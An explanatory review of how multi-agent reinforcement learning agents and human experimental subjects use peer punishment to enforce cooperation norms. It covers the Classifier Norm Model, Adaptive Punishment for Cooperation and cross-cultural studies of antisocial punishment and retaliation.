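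From these records, each agent trains a classifier of its own. This is a neural network Ψ that takes in a picture and gives the probability that an agent seeing it would fire. Training reduces the loss

L = −(1/M) Σ [z log Ψ(c) + (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ(c))]

where M is the number of opportunities in the record. If an agent fired and the classifier had put the probability at 0.9, that opportunity adds only about 0.1 to the sum. If the classifier had put it at 0.1, it adds 2.3, and training shifts the network much more.

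The agent also needs a reason to act on the prediction. For this, the designers add a pseudo-reward to what the agent earns in the game:

- +α if it fires and Ψ ≥ 0.5 for what it sees
- −β if it fires and Ψ < 0.5
- 0 if it does not fire

The pseudo-reward deals with the second-order free-rider problem by giving each agent a motive to punish, as envy did for the agents of Hughes and colleagues. But envy is always directed at whoever is ahead, whereas these agents learn whom to punish. Envious agents also have to know what all the others earn. Vinitsky and colleagues wanted to avoid this requirement, because a company may not want to reveal what its self-driving cars are rewarded for, and a human driver could not broadcast it. Their agents learn instead from sanctions, which others can observe, just as nearby drivers can hear a horn.

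Nothing in the pseudo-reward pays an agent to obey the norm. An agent complies only because the others fire at it when it doesn't.

### Games with more than one way to cooperate

Vinitsky and colleagues tested the design in two games where agents choose among several ways of cooperating and gain little unless most choose the same one.

The first is Allelopathic Harvest, a smaller version of the crop game in which berries ripen faster the more plants share their colour. Sixteen agents share a field of 384 plants, which they can replant in red, green or blue. Half the agents favour red, half favour green, and none favour blue. A favourite berry is again worth 2 points and any other berry 1.

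The second, Clean Up with Startup Problem, changes the river-cleaning game so that agents must choose which of two kinds of pollution to clean. Apples grow faster the more one kind outweighs the other, so if half the agents clean one kind and half clean the other, their work achieves nothing.

In both games, an agent takes on the colour of the work it last did and turns grey if it eats without working, so others can see what it has been doing. Unlike the mark in the forbidden-berry game, the colour does not indicate whether the agent should be punished, and there is no fixed reward for punishing it.

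In an early version of the berry game, agents learned to replant berries only to avoid being mistaken for free-riders. The designers then changed the rule so that eating is less likely to turn an agent grey once most of the field is one colour.

A first hit from the beam freezes the target for 25 steps and leaves a mark that fades after 50 steps. A second hit before the mark fades removes the target for another 25 steps and deducts 10 points.

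### What happens after one zap

Suppose that early in the berry game, agents meet grey and red neighbours equally often but, by chance, fire at grey ones in 6% of opportunities and at red ones in 3%. One agent now zaps a grey neighbour, which freezes and misses some berries. All sixteen classifiers receive the record of the zap.

Because zaps are rare, Vinitsky and colleagues train the classifiers on a sample of 32 opportunities in which an agent fired and 1,024 in which it did not, and give the two groups equal weight. If the classifiers learned the actual rates instead, they would never recommend punishing anyone, because 6% is far below the threshold of 0.5. With equal weighting, a classifier's output exceeds 0.5 whenever agents fire at that kind of target more often than average. In the example, a well-trained classifier gives about 0.58 for a grey target and 0.40 for a red one. An act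 can therefore count as disapproved even though agents punish it only 6% of the time.

The next agent that meets a grey neighbour gets a bonus of α = 0.2 for firing, but would lose β = 0.4 for firing at a red one. As agents learn this, they fire more at grey neighbours and less at red ones. If the firing rates move to 10% for grey and 1% for red, the classifiers' outputs move to 0.66 and 0.15. The agents then have a clear rule to enforce, which grew out of a small chance difference.

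The targets also learn from the same zaps. A grey agent that starts planting red gets zapped less often, so planting becomes more worthwhile. Vinitsky and colleagues call the whole process a bandwagon effect, which pushes agents to work and to do the same kind of work.

### Better aim with the same number of zaps

Vinitsky and colleagues ran the berry game 20 times and the cleaning game 10 times, and compared the results with agents that learned the same way but without the pseudo-reward. In the berry game, the most common colour came to cover more than half the field on average. In the cleaning game, groups concentrated on one kind of pollution. The collective return, which includes losses from being zapped but excludes the pseudo-rewards, rose in both games.

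The gain must have come from a change in how agents used the beam rather than from less fighting, since the number of zaps stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game.

The tagging experiments of 2017 lacked this kind of evidence. Vinitsky and colleagues gathered it in the berry game by comparing how likely agents of different colours were to be hit. Switching to the main crop, whether from free-riding or from the second most common crop, reduced an agent's risk of being hit more with the Classifier Norm Model than without it. The punishment therefore discouraged both free-riding and planting the wrong crop.

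Some of the zapping may still have been competition. A grey agent has just eaten, so it is probably standing among berries that its neighbours also want. Vinitsky and colleagues note that the classifiers quickly became accurate from a single picture, which suggests that the groups' first norms were very simple. One of their guesses is "zap an agent if it might compete with you over a visible berry". If so, a habit of fighting over food became the group's rule, and agents then received the pseudo-reward for following it.

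The method also relies heavily on the colours, because a classifier that sees one picture can only learn norms about what is visible in it. It could not learn to disapprove of an agent that broke a promise, unless the act left a visible trace. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest using short video clips instead.

### Why a group can forget a rule that everyone obeys

Vinitsky and colleagues tested which parts of the design mattered by changing one part at a time in the cleaning game, with ten runs for each change.

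| Change to the design | Effect on the collective return |
|---|---|
| The classifier keeps learning throughout | Rises steeply at first, then soon falls |
| Each agent learns only from sanctions it saw itself | Better than without a classifier, but below the full design |
| α and β both set to 0.9, instead of α = 1 and β = 2 | Slightly below the full design, still better than without a classifier |

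The third change matters because an apple is worth 1 point. An agent that freezes a well-behaved neighbour to get one more apple gains nothing if the penalty for firing at the wrong target is 2, but gains slightly if it is 0.9. The return fell only a little, which suggests the method does not need a penalty large enough to rule out every selfish zap. The berry game supports this, since β was only 0.4 there and every berry was worth at least 1.

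An agent that learns only from the sanctions it has seen has far fewer examples, so its idea of what the group punishes is less accurate. Learning this way still helped, which is encouraging for settings where nobody keeps a public record. The method failed in a later test with two players, a group with hardly any wider opinion to learn from.

The first change did the most damage. In the full design, each classifier stops learning after a set time, which is 50 million steps in the cleaning game. When the classifiers kept learning, groups learned to cooperate and then lost much of what they had gained. Vinitsky and colleagues could not establish the cause, but they offer two explanations.

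One problem is that the classifiers can forget what to punish. A neural network stores what it has learned in a single set of weights, and every new example adjusts them. While some agents free-ride, the record contains many examples of grey agents being punished. Once every agent works, such examples stop arriving, and training on other scenes gradually overwrites what the network learned about grey agents. When an agent tries free-riding again, the classifiers no longer recommend punishing it, and free-riding spreads.

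The other, worse explanation is that the classifiers learn to recommend punishing cooperators. Agents always zap at random now and then, and when no free-riders are left, they zap cooperators. The classifiers are quite likely to learn from these zaps because each training batch gives zaps as much weight as everything else, however rare they have become. The classifier therefore learns whatever distinguishes the agents still being zapped, and with the free-riders gone, it can only find differences among cooperators.

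Freezing the classifier prevents both problems, but somebody has to decide when the group has learned the right norm. Vinitsky and colleagues chose the moment by running the games without freezing and noting when the classifiers became more than 90% accurate, averaged over zaps and non-zaps. At that point the classifiers agree with the group, but the group may not have settled on a sensible norm. A frozen classifier also cannot learn a new norm if the game changes. Another common remedy for forgetting is to store old examples and mix them into later training, which would preserve the old norm without stopping all learning.

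Harmless rules might also help. Köster and colleagues describe an earlier simulation by Hadfield-Menell and others in which such "silly rules" gave individuals a more accurate idea of whether their society enforced rules in general. If people are occasionally punished for breaking a rule about hats, everyone regularly sees that rules are enforced. But this only works for agents that can generalise from one rule to another. A classifier that has learned to recognise grey agents would learn nothing about them from seeing an agent punished for something else.

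### When not everyone should do the same thing

Under the norms described so far, everyone should behave the same way, but some groups need their members to do different jobs. Yaman and colleagues (2023) study this case in *The emergence of division of labour through decentralized social sanctioning*. Some necessary jobs bring lower rewards than others, so each self-interested learner would rather leave them to somebody else, but everyone suffers if a job goes undone. Groups learned to fill all the necessary roles when their agents sanctioned one another under a model of social norms. The sanctions shifted rewards from roles that benefited an agent at the others' expense to necessary roles that were poorly rewarded. Fines alone achieved less in the river-cleaning game.

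Agents can also learn to judge one another by assigning reputations instead of firing a beam. *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents LR2 (Learning with Reputation Reward), in which each agent learns one policy for deciding whether to cooperate and another for deciding what reputation to give each neighbour. That reputation affects the reward the neighbour learns from, so an agent can use it to steer the neighbour's behaviour, and it learns to do so in its own interest. Wu and Silva's gossiping agents, by contrast, followed fixed rules about which acts deserved a bad reputation.

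LR2 increased cooperation in several social dilemmas played on a grid, partly because cooperators formed clusters. The method needs no shared record or prewritten norm, but the designer must make each agent's reward depend partly on how its neighbours rate it. An agent rewarded only with the game's payoff could ignore a bad reputation, unless that reputation led others to treat it worse.

### Norms that nobody would choose

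The Classifier Norm Model amplifies whatever pattern of punishment comes first, even a poor one. In the berry game, Vinitsky and colleagues found that many groups drifted towards planting blue. If agents happen to plant blue early on and fire at those that don't, the classifiers learn to label planting blue as approved, and the field stays largely blue.

We can calculate how bad this is from the game's growth rule. At each step, a plant grows a berry with a probability of 0.0000025 times the number of plants of its colour. The figures below assume that agents eat every berry as soon as it appears.

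| Field of 384 plants | Berries per 1,000 steps | Points per 1,000 steps, whole group |
|---|---|---|
| All red or all green | 369 | About 550, if all agents eat equally |
| All blue | 369 | 369 |
| A third of each colour | 123 | At most 205 |

A blue field earns the group a third less than a red or green one, but much more than an evenly mixed field, even if every red and green berry in the mixed field goes to an agent that likes it. The blue norm is a poor choice, but on these figures it is much better than no norm. Agents that like green lose nothing if the group plants blue instead of red, since either is worth 1 point to them. Only half the agents would gain from a switch to red, and the other half from a switch to green. An agent that starts to replant the field alone does extra work and gets zapped for it.

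People will enforce norms that leave their group worse off than having no norm. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) changed the public goods game so that contributing did the group no good. They put 232 people into groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round, a player could pay up to 20 units into the pot. In one version, every unit returned 0.25 to each of the four players, so the group broke even. In the other, every unit returned 0.20 to each player, so if someone paid in 20 units, each player got 4 and the group lost 4 overall. In half the groups, players could also spend 1 unit to fine another player 3.

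| Return to each player per unit | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (group breaks even) | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.20 (group loses) | 0.7 | 3.4 |

Almost three quarters of those who could punish did so at least once. As in ordinary public goods games, the people who contributed most did most of the punishing, and those who contributed least received most of it.

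In the version where contributing lost money, players who could punish earned 10.8 units less over the whole experiment. That is exactly what their extra contributions would have cost them (2.7 × 0.2 × 20), so the figure seems to leave out fees and fines, which cost more. In the first 19 rounds, each group handed out 39 penalty points on average, and each point destroyed 4 units, so players lost another 39 units each on average. A few very punitive groups account for much of this, since the median was only 12 points.

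The players could not have been taking revenge on particular people, because the experimenters changed everyone's label after each round. But they may have had a selfish motive. A punisher gains 0.2 from each unit someone else contributes, so fining people into contributing can leave the punisher better off even when the group loses.

To find out whether there was also a norm, Abbink and colleagues showed 115 other people the instructions for the losing version and asked them how appropriate each possible contribution was. The researchers paid these people for matching the most common answer, which encourages people to report what they think others believe. More than half rated contributing nothing, the best choice for the group, as "very inappropriate", whether or not the game they read about allowed punishment.

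Some of these people first saw the record of a real game. Those who saw more punishment more strongly condemned contributing nothing (a rank correlation of 0.67 among 30 people). This resembles the classifier, which also learns what is wrong from what the group punishes. But games with more punishment probably differed in other ways too, such as how much people contributed, so the punishment may not have caused the stronger condemnation. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* examines whether people who watch others punish some offences learn a general rule that they apply to new ones. According to the paper, informal rules about how to punish vary a great deal between societies, which suggests that people can learn them, though how they do so is still unknown.

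The people in Abbink and colleagues' experiment most likely brought their norm to the game, either as a rule of fairness ("if I contribute, so should you") or as a general approval of generosity, and applied it where it did harm. Their experiment shows that punishment can keep a bad norm going. In the berry game, a group of learners can arrive at a poor norm even without prior beliefs.

In both cases, the punishers ignore results. Abbink and colleagues think this is partly unavoidable, because every fine destroys value at first, so someone who punished only when it was immediately efficient would never punish. Agents in the Classifier Norm Model ignore results by design, because they receive the same α for agreeing with their group whether the group's norm feeds everyone or leaves them all with blue berries.

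## How can an agent decide how hard to punish and when to stop?

The agents that Vinitsky and colleagues designed get the same bonus for punishing a slight offence as a serious one, whether or not earlier punishment changed anything. Fines usually take points from both sides, so an agent that punishes too hard or for too long wastes its own points as well as its target's. Later designs either let the punisher recover the points it loses or tie punishment to the harm done and the target's response.

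### A fine for a correct guess

*Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents* (Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien, 2021) fixed the size of the fine but made punishing profitable. At each step, the program pairs the agents at random. Each agent chooses whether to cooperate, and may also name an action to fine its partner for. The fine passes from the partner to the punisher only if the partner takes that action. Punishing carries no fee, and the transfer leaves the collective return unchanged.

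Independent Q-learners with this power cooperated more than 90% of the time in public goods games with 32, 64 and 128 agents. Without it, cooperation was low and unstable. In a 16-agent version, only some agents could punish. Late in training, those agents earned more than the rest, however many of them there were, so no agent had a reason to leave the punishing to others.

The punisher earns the fine for any correct guess, whether the partner cooperated or defected. Early in training, many agents defected, so guessing "defect" paid well and made defecting expensive. By the end of the 64-agent game, about 60 agents were cooperating. An agent that guessed "cooperate" would then have been right about 94% of the time, collecting a fine of 160 for each correct guess, compared with about 6% of the time for one that guessed "defect". Around 50 agents still guessed "defect", while the other 14 or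 so had switched to fining cooperators.

So cooperation survived because most agents did not discover that fining cooperators would have earned them more reward. Schmid and colleagues found no stable equilibrium in the two-player version either, and they suggest that learning settles on cooperation because the agents explore less and less. If the agents had kept exploring, more of them might have discovered the more rewarding strategy.

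### Learning which actions do harm

Tang and colleagues, in May 2026, tied the fine to the harm an action does. In their method, Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation (APC), agent i has a neural network called a defection predictor. It takes in what i sees and what the remaining agents are doing, and gives a probability σ(a) to each action a that agent j could take. Despite the name, σ(a) does not forecast what j will do. Training moves probability towards the actions that would leave i worst off, by maximising

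J = average of (−r) + βH(σ)

Here r is i's reward from the game when j's action is drawn from σ. H(σ) is the entropy of σ, which is highest when all actions are equally likely, and β sets its weight. The best σ(a) is proportional to exp(−r(a)/β), where r(a) is i's reward if j takes action a, so actions that harm i less get lower probability. Without the entropy term, the most harmful action would get all the probability.

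If j can choose among K actions, an action counts as defection when σ(a) > 1/K. Agent i then imposes a fraction w of the full fine δ, and pays the same fraction of the fee c:

w = σ(a) / (the largest σ) if σ(a) > 1/K, and w = 0 otherwise

Tang and colleagues tested the grading in a version of their public goods game with two partial contributions, labelled 0.1 and 0.2. The calculation below assumes that these labels are the amounts contributed and sets β at 0.3, a value picked for illustration. With five players and a multiplier of 3, each unit that j contributes gives i 0.6.

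| j contributes | i receives from it | σ(a) | Defection (σ above 0.25)? | Calculated w | Reported w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.38 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.31 | Yes | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.26 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.05 | No | 0 | 0 |

The trained network's fines are close to what the formula predicts. In a modified stag hunt with three ways of hunting a hare, two of them more damaging than the ordinary one, the network set fines of 1, 0.543 and 0.360 times the maximum for these three actions and 0 for everything else.

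Graded fines should help an agent that learns in small steps. Suppose the four other agents each fine a free-rider 0.7, for a total of 2.8. If the fine were the same for every shortfall, a free-rider that raised its contribution from 0 to 0.1 would lose 0.04 and still be fined the full 2.8. Under the reported grading, the same step cuts the total fine to 2.21, so the agent is better off immediately and has a reason to contribute more. Tang and colleagues did not compare graded with flat fines, so it is unclear how much grading helps in practice.

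### Giving up on agents that don't respond

APC also lowers the probability p that i punishes j's defections if past punishment has not worked. It divides time into windows of equal length and records f, the share of steps in each window in which j defected by i's reckoning. Then

p = 1 − (windows in which punishment failed) / (windows judged so far)

The method counts punishment as failed in a window if f did not fall from the window before, or if f was within a small tolerance ε of its average over all earlier windows. If f is below ε, however, punishment counts as successful, since there is hardly any defection left to prevent. Windows 0 and 1 count as successes by default.

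Suppose ε is 0.05 and j defected in 80% of the steps in window 0.

| Window | f | Did punishment work? | p in the next window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | Yes | 1 |
| 2 | 0.60 | No | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.62 | No | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.30 | Yes | 0.50 |

If agent j contributes 0.1 in window 5, agent i has a 50% chance of fining it 0.79 × 0.7 = 0.55, so the expected fine is about 0.28.

Against an agent that always defects, p falls to a half in window 3 and a tenth in window 11. Over the first 100 windows, i does only about seven windows' worth of punishing. In Tang and colleagues' tests against scripted opponents, APC agents fined a constant defector often at first and then less and less, and they spared a constant cooperator. Agents with p fixed at 1 kept fining the constant defector at the same rate.

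A defector can exploit this by holding out. With four punishers and a full fine of 0.7, free-riding is unprofitable only if each of them punishes more than one time in seven. A constant defector pushes p below that level by window 9 and profits from free-riding from then on. Old failures also count as much as recent ones, so after 20 windows of failure, an agent has to improve for about 20 more before p returns to a half. A window counts as a failure even if p was already so low that i hardly punished.

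### Four games and seven rivals

Tang and colleagues compared APC with other methods in four games on a grid. They set the fee equal to the fine and chose a fine that would offset the gain from defecting, so the designer has to know roughly what that gain is.

| Game | Agents | Cooperating | Defecting | Fee and fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 2 | Taking only coins of one's own colour, for 1 point each | Taking the partner's coins too, which costs the partner 2 points each | 1.1 |
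| Snowdrift | 4 | Clearing a snow pile, which gives everyone 6 points and costs the clearer 4 | Waiting for somebody else to clear it | 2.1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | Hunting a stag with at least one other agent, for 10 shared points | Hunting a hare alone, for 1 point | 0.4 |
| Foraging | 12 | Leaving the forbidden berries alone | Eating a forbidden berry for 4 points, which permanently cuts the value of ordinary berries from 3 to 1 | 0.7 |

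The Stag Hunt and Snowdrift are milder dilemmas than the prisoner's dilemma. In Snowdrift, for instance, an agent that clears a snow pile alone still makes a net gain of 2 points.

Four of the seven rival methods were not designed around punishment, so the researchers gave them a punishing action. The four were an ordinary actor-critic learner, LOLA (which accounts for how other agents will learn), a method that rewards agents for influencing one another, and D3C, in which agents mix their rewards. The other three were Schmid and colleagues' method, the Classifier Norm Model, and a method with a separate punishment network trained to raise the whole group's reward.

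APC did best in all four games. D3C was usually the closest rival, but in Foraging it did worse than the ordinary learner. Schmid and colleagues' method also did worse than the ordinary learner in every game except the Coin Game. Tang and colleagues attribute that method's poor results to the income from penalties, which they say distracted its agents from the game itself. In Foraging, none of the rival methods stopped the special agents from eating forbidden berries.

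The Classifier Norm Model did worst in the Coin Game, where both agents ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins. Two agents are a poor test of a method designed for groups, because if both start punishing everything, there are no more restrained agents to correct them. But the method also failed to produce cooperation in the games with four and twelve agents, which this problem doesn't explain. The version that Tang and colleagues cite comes from Yaman and colleagues' work on division of labour, so the results may not apply to Vinitsky and colleagues' original design.

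### Which part does the work?

To find out which parts of APC matter, the researchers replaced the trained predictor with a random network in one test and fixed p at 1 in another. The figures are collective returns before fees and fines.

| Version | Coin Game | Snowdrift | Stag Hunt | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full APC | 24.628 | 119.618 | 18.960 | 439.283 |
| Random predictor | 0.010 | 31.804 | 0.014 | 60.645 |
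| p fixed at 1 | 24.617 | 119.458 | 18.959 | 438.760 |

The predictor is essential. With random fines, the agents in the Stag Hunt caught almost no hares or stags. In the Coin Game, two agents would score near zero if they took every coin regardless of colour, since taking one of the partner's coins gives the taker 1 point and takes 2 from the partner.

Adapting p raised returns by less than 0.2% in every game. Tang and colleagues explain that when all the agents use APC, they soon stop defecting, so there is little punishment to avoid. But the table could not have shown a saving, because adapting p is meant to avoid wasted fees and the returns leave fees out. The evidence for this part of the method comes from the tests against scripted opponents.

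The learning curves in the comparison with other methods leave out fees and fines too. In the Coin Game, taking the partner's coin lowers the pair's total by 1 point, and a full fine with its fee lowers it by another 2.2. In the five-player public goods game, one free-rider cuts the group's earnings from 10 to 8, and four full fines at these settings would cut them to 2.4. Losses from fees and fines should be small by the end of training, when few agents defect, but they could be large earlier, so the curves are weak evidence that APC agents are better off while they learn.

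### Who decides to punish?

Tang and colleagues dismiss methods in which punishing rewards the punisher as "clearly unrealistic", but their own agents don't decide whether to punish. Each agent learns a policy for its moves in the game, while punishment follows automatically from the two formulas. Punishing lowers the reward from which the policy learns, but an agent could avoid punishing only by staying away from offenders, since agents can punish only those they can see.

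APC therefore bypasses the second-order free-rider problem. In a chapter of *Property Rights and Land Policies* (Ingram and Hong, 2009), Ostrom reports that some, but not all, users of shared resources pay to sanction rule-breakers. APC builds that willingness into every agent. If agents had different owners, an owner could remove the punishment rule from its agent, save the fees and still benefit from the fines others impose.

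Some methods leave more of the decision to the agent. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), an agent learns how much reward to give each of the others for what they do. It adjusts these amounts to increase its own reward from the game, accounting for how the incentives change the others' policies. A fine set this way would grow only as long as increasing it raised the punisher's own reward. But the agent would need a model of how the others learn, which APC does not require.

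The proof that APC converges to cooperation also assumes that every other player fines every free-rider in full and nobody fines a contributor. Cooperation then follows from the five-player game's deterrence condition, 4δ > 0.4. The proof does not show that the predictor will identify free-riders, and it leaves out p. With p included, the condition becomes 4δp > 0.4, which fails once the punishers have mostly stopped punishing.

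### Harm is not the same as defection

The predictor learns which actions lower agent i's own reward. This works well in the Coin Game, because the only way to harm the partner is to take its coins. In a crowded orchard, a neighbour that carefully leaves apples to regrow may still eat one that i was about to pick. Because this lowers i's reward, i could learn to punish the neighbour even though it harvests carefully. Agent i also has no reason to treat another agent's behaviour as defection if it harms only third parties.

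The formula also measures severity against the worst thing j could do at that moment, so a tiny harm can draw the full fine. Suppose j has two options, and the worse one leaves i 0.01 points worse off. With β at 0.3, the predictor would ideally give that option a probability of about 0.508. The option counts as defection because its probability is above one half, and it draws the full fine of 0.7 because that probability is also the largest. This does not always happen, since harmless actions drew no fine in the modified stag hunt, but it could happen in games where agents often affect each other slightly.

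Training the predictor only on the game's reward has the advantage that fines do not count as harm, so an agent has no built-in reason to retaliate against whoever fined it.

### Graduated sanctions

Communities that manage their own forests, fisheries and irrigation have long fitted the punishment to the offence. Ostrom found this practice in so many lasting communities that she made it the fifth of her eight design principles. According to *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, people who break the rules in these communities are likely to face graduated sanctions, based on the seriousness and context of the offence. Other users, or officials who answer to the users, may impose these sanctions.

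Sanctions can rise with the size or number of offences, as Zosh, Pape and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evolving Sustainable Institutions in Agent-Based Simulations with Learning*. A small first violation might bring a small fine, and repeated violations might end in banishment. They contrast this with draconian sanctions, which punish every violation at or near the maximum.

APC's fines are graduated by size, but it treats repeat offenders in the opposite way to what Ostrom described, because an agent that keeps defecting is punished less and less often. Tang and colleagues summarise their method as "the more frequent the defections, the harsher the punishment", but their formulas do not do this. The fine depends on the action, and p falls when defection persists. A village can escalate until it expels the offender, but an APC agent has no punishment stronger than δ, so it makes some sense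 for the agent to stop punishing.

The evidence that graduated sanctions work better is mixed. In a laboratory experiment with people, Van Klingeren and Buskens (2024), in *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*, found that graduated punishment based on the offender's history was more effective in the long term than strict punishment. But De Moor, Farjam and colleagues (2021), in *Taking sanctioning seriously*, found graduated sanctions less important in historical European commons than Ostrom had suggested. Commoners kept them mainly for immediate threats to the resource, and those who could govern themselves used fewer sanctions of any kind. Zosh and colleagues also cite a study of South Korean fishing communities, which needed graduated sanctions to manage mobile species but not stationary ones.

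Their own simulation suggests why the answer varies. Four learning agents harvest a shared resource, and a simulated planner tests different fines to maximize the group's welfare. The group does best if each agent takes 2 units, but a selfish agent takes the maximum of 5. For agents that are perfectly rational apart from occasional slips, the smallest sufficient fines are about 0.75, 1.49 and 2.22 for taking 3, 4 and 5 units. These rise in nearly equal steps, so the planner has no reason to be especially lenient on small offences when agents are rational.

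Learning agents have to try overharvesting to find out what fine it brings. Graduated fines waste less while agents are learning, but draconian fines make the lesson clearer. When the fines were lost to the group, a central planner chose graduated ones, but only if agents drew on their experience of similar situations. When the planner could return the money, harsh fines no longer made the group poorer, and it chose draconian ones. Peer fines are normally lost, as in APC, which is a reason to graduate them. But the result does not show that peers would arrive at the same schedule without a planner.

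### Punishing where most already cooperate

Context can also mean how the rest of the group behaves. In *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games*, Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2025) simulated players on a lattice who play in overlapping groups of five and tend to copy neighbours that earn more. Some players cooperate, some defect, and some cooperate and also pay a fee to impose a fixed fine on defectors. A fourth kind cooperates and doubles both the fine and the fee in any group where at least half the members cooperate.

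Doubling the fine costs each punisher less and hurts each defector more in groups with few defectors and many punishers. Suppose the fine is 0.5 and punishers pay a fee of 0.4 for each player they fine. In a group with one defector and four of these flexible punishers, doubling both amounts means that each punisher pays 0.8 and the defector loses 4. In a group with three defectors and two punishers, each punisher would pay 2.4, because it has three players to fine, and each defector would lose only 2. The flexible punishers therefore punish less among defectors and most heavily along the edges of cooperative areas, where a player that switches to cooperation also makes its neighbours' groups more cooperative.

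With a multiplier of 2.5 and a fee of 0.4, defectors no longer dominated the population once the basic fine reached about 0.46. When Lee and colleagues reversed the rule, so that punishers doubled the fine where cooperators were in the minority, the threshold was 0.54. The 15% difference is between two opposite ways of escalating, although they describe it as a saving over uniform enforcement. It is only an indirect comparison with uniform fines, because under the reversed rule the flexible punishers almost disappeared and players with a fixed fine did most of the punishing.

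The saving also applies only to the basic fine. A flexible punisher with a basic fine of 0.46 imposes a fine of 0.92 in a cooperative group and pays double the fee to do so. Lee and colleagues did not report total spending on punishment, so they have not shown that the rule reduces that total. Once the fee reached about 0.7, defectors took over under both rules.

The flexible punishers and the APC agents both avoid fines that would achieve little. But if a defector in a cooperative group never changed, the APC agents would gradually stop fining it, while the flexible punishers would keep fining it double. Each response suits its setting. On the lattice, players copy successful neighbours, so fining a stubborn defector still makes others less likely to copy it. Independent learners adjust only to their own rewards, so they learn nothing from a fine on another agent unless it changes that agent's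 behaviour.

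## What happens when cooperators are punished?

An agent that can fine a free-rider can usually fine a cooperator too. Economists paid little attention to this for years, because people rarely fined cooperators at the American and Western European universities where they ran most of their experiments. Elsewhere, people did so often enough to cancel out the benefit of punishment.

### The same game in sixteen cities

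In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) had 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities play the same public goods game. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. Each player received 20 tokens per round, and every token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four members. In the rounds with punishment, a player could assign up to ten points to each of the others. Each point cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3. Players never learned who had punished them.

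The researchers call a fine antisocial if the target contributed at least as much as the punisher. This definition is broad enough to include fines that free-riders impose on other free-riders.

| City, from most to least antisocial punishment | Average contribution without punishment (of 20) | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |
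| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 | +2.4 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | +1.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 | +0.3 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 | +5.3 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 | +6.9 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 | +5.9 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 | +6.6 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 | +8.1 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
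| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |

Cities differed only slightly in how they punished free-riders, but a great deal in how they punished everyone else. When punishment was allowed, players contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (a rank correlation of −0.90). In five cities, the option to punish did not significantly change contributions.

A player who keeps all 20 tokens instead of contributing them gains 20 × 0.6 = 12 tokens, which equals the fine from four punishment points. Fines therefore deter free-riding only if a free-rider can expect over four more points than a contributor. If the group gives free-riders five points and contributors none, free-riding loses money. If it still gives free-riders five but also gives contributors two, the difference is only three points, and free-riding is profitable again.

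Herrmann and colleagues also compared groups that had started with similar contributions. Each additional point of antisocial punishment, averaged over the group, was associated with 2.2 fewer tokens contributed per round, or 1.3 fewer after adjusting for differences between cities. Each additional point of punishment aimed at free-riders was associated with only about 0.5 more tokens. On these estimates, it would take roughly three or four points of punishment aimed at free-riders to offset one antisocial point, though these associations don't prove that punishment caused the differences in contributions.

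To see whether the pattern reflected life outside the laboratory, the researchers compared it with surveys that ask people how justifiable it is to evade taxes, claim benefits fraudulently or dodge fares. In countries where people condemned these acts more strongly, players fined free-riders more and cooperators less. Antisocial punishment was also lower where the rule of law was stronger. These are correlations between national averages and the behaviour of a few dozen students per city, so they cannot show whether norms and courts restrain antisocial punishment or whether something else affects all three.

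### Striking back

Players in the sixteen cities did not know who had fined them, so they had to guess whom to take revenge on. Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, ran an experiment in which players could target their revenge. An earlier draft, *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004), describes the procedure. After contributing and fining, players found out who had fined them and could pay to fine those people back. Players' identification numbers changed every round, so they could not single out the same people for revenge in the next round.

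Cooperators became less willing to punish free-riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups that could not punish. According to *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners*, players retaliated against about a quarter of fines.

In the five-player game with a fee and fine of 0.3, a one-in-four chance of an equal fine in return raises the expected cost of punishing from 0.3 to only 0.375, which may not be enough to deter it. But the one-in-four rate counts only the fines that people were willing to impose. They presumably avoided fining those who seemed most likely to retaliate, so the threat of retaliation could protect many free-riders who never had to carry it out.

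The same paper describes a 2014 experiment by Balafoutas and others that supports this. A third party could punish a player for taking money from someone else. When that player could retaliate, third parties punished much less, but players did not take money any more often. Retaliation also seems to limit what punishment can achieve over longer horizons. Engelmann and Nikiforakis let groups play for 30 rounds with few restrictions on who could punish whom or when, and found no evidence that punishment raised earnings.

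### Revenge, rivalry or something else?

Herrmann and colleagues' main explanation for antisocial punishment is revenge. Across all cities, players who had received more fines in one round fined cooperators more in the next. But *Punishment Strategies across Societies* (2021) points out that among the eight cities with the most antisocial punishment, this link was statistically significant only in Samara and Seoul.

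The 2021 paper also reports a new experiment with 192 students in Haifa. Some stayed in the same group, while others never met the same person twice and so could not take revenge on whoever had fined them. Both groups spent similar amounts on fining cooperators, and having been fined in the previous round made no difference. These results don't support revenge as an explanation for punishing cooperators, but the comparison is weak because it includes only five independent sessions with changing groups.

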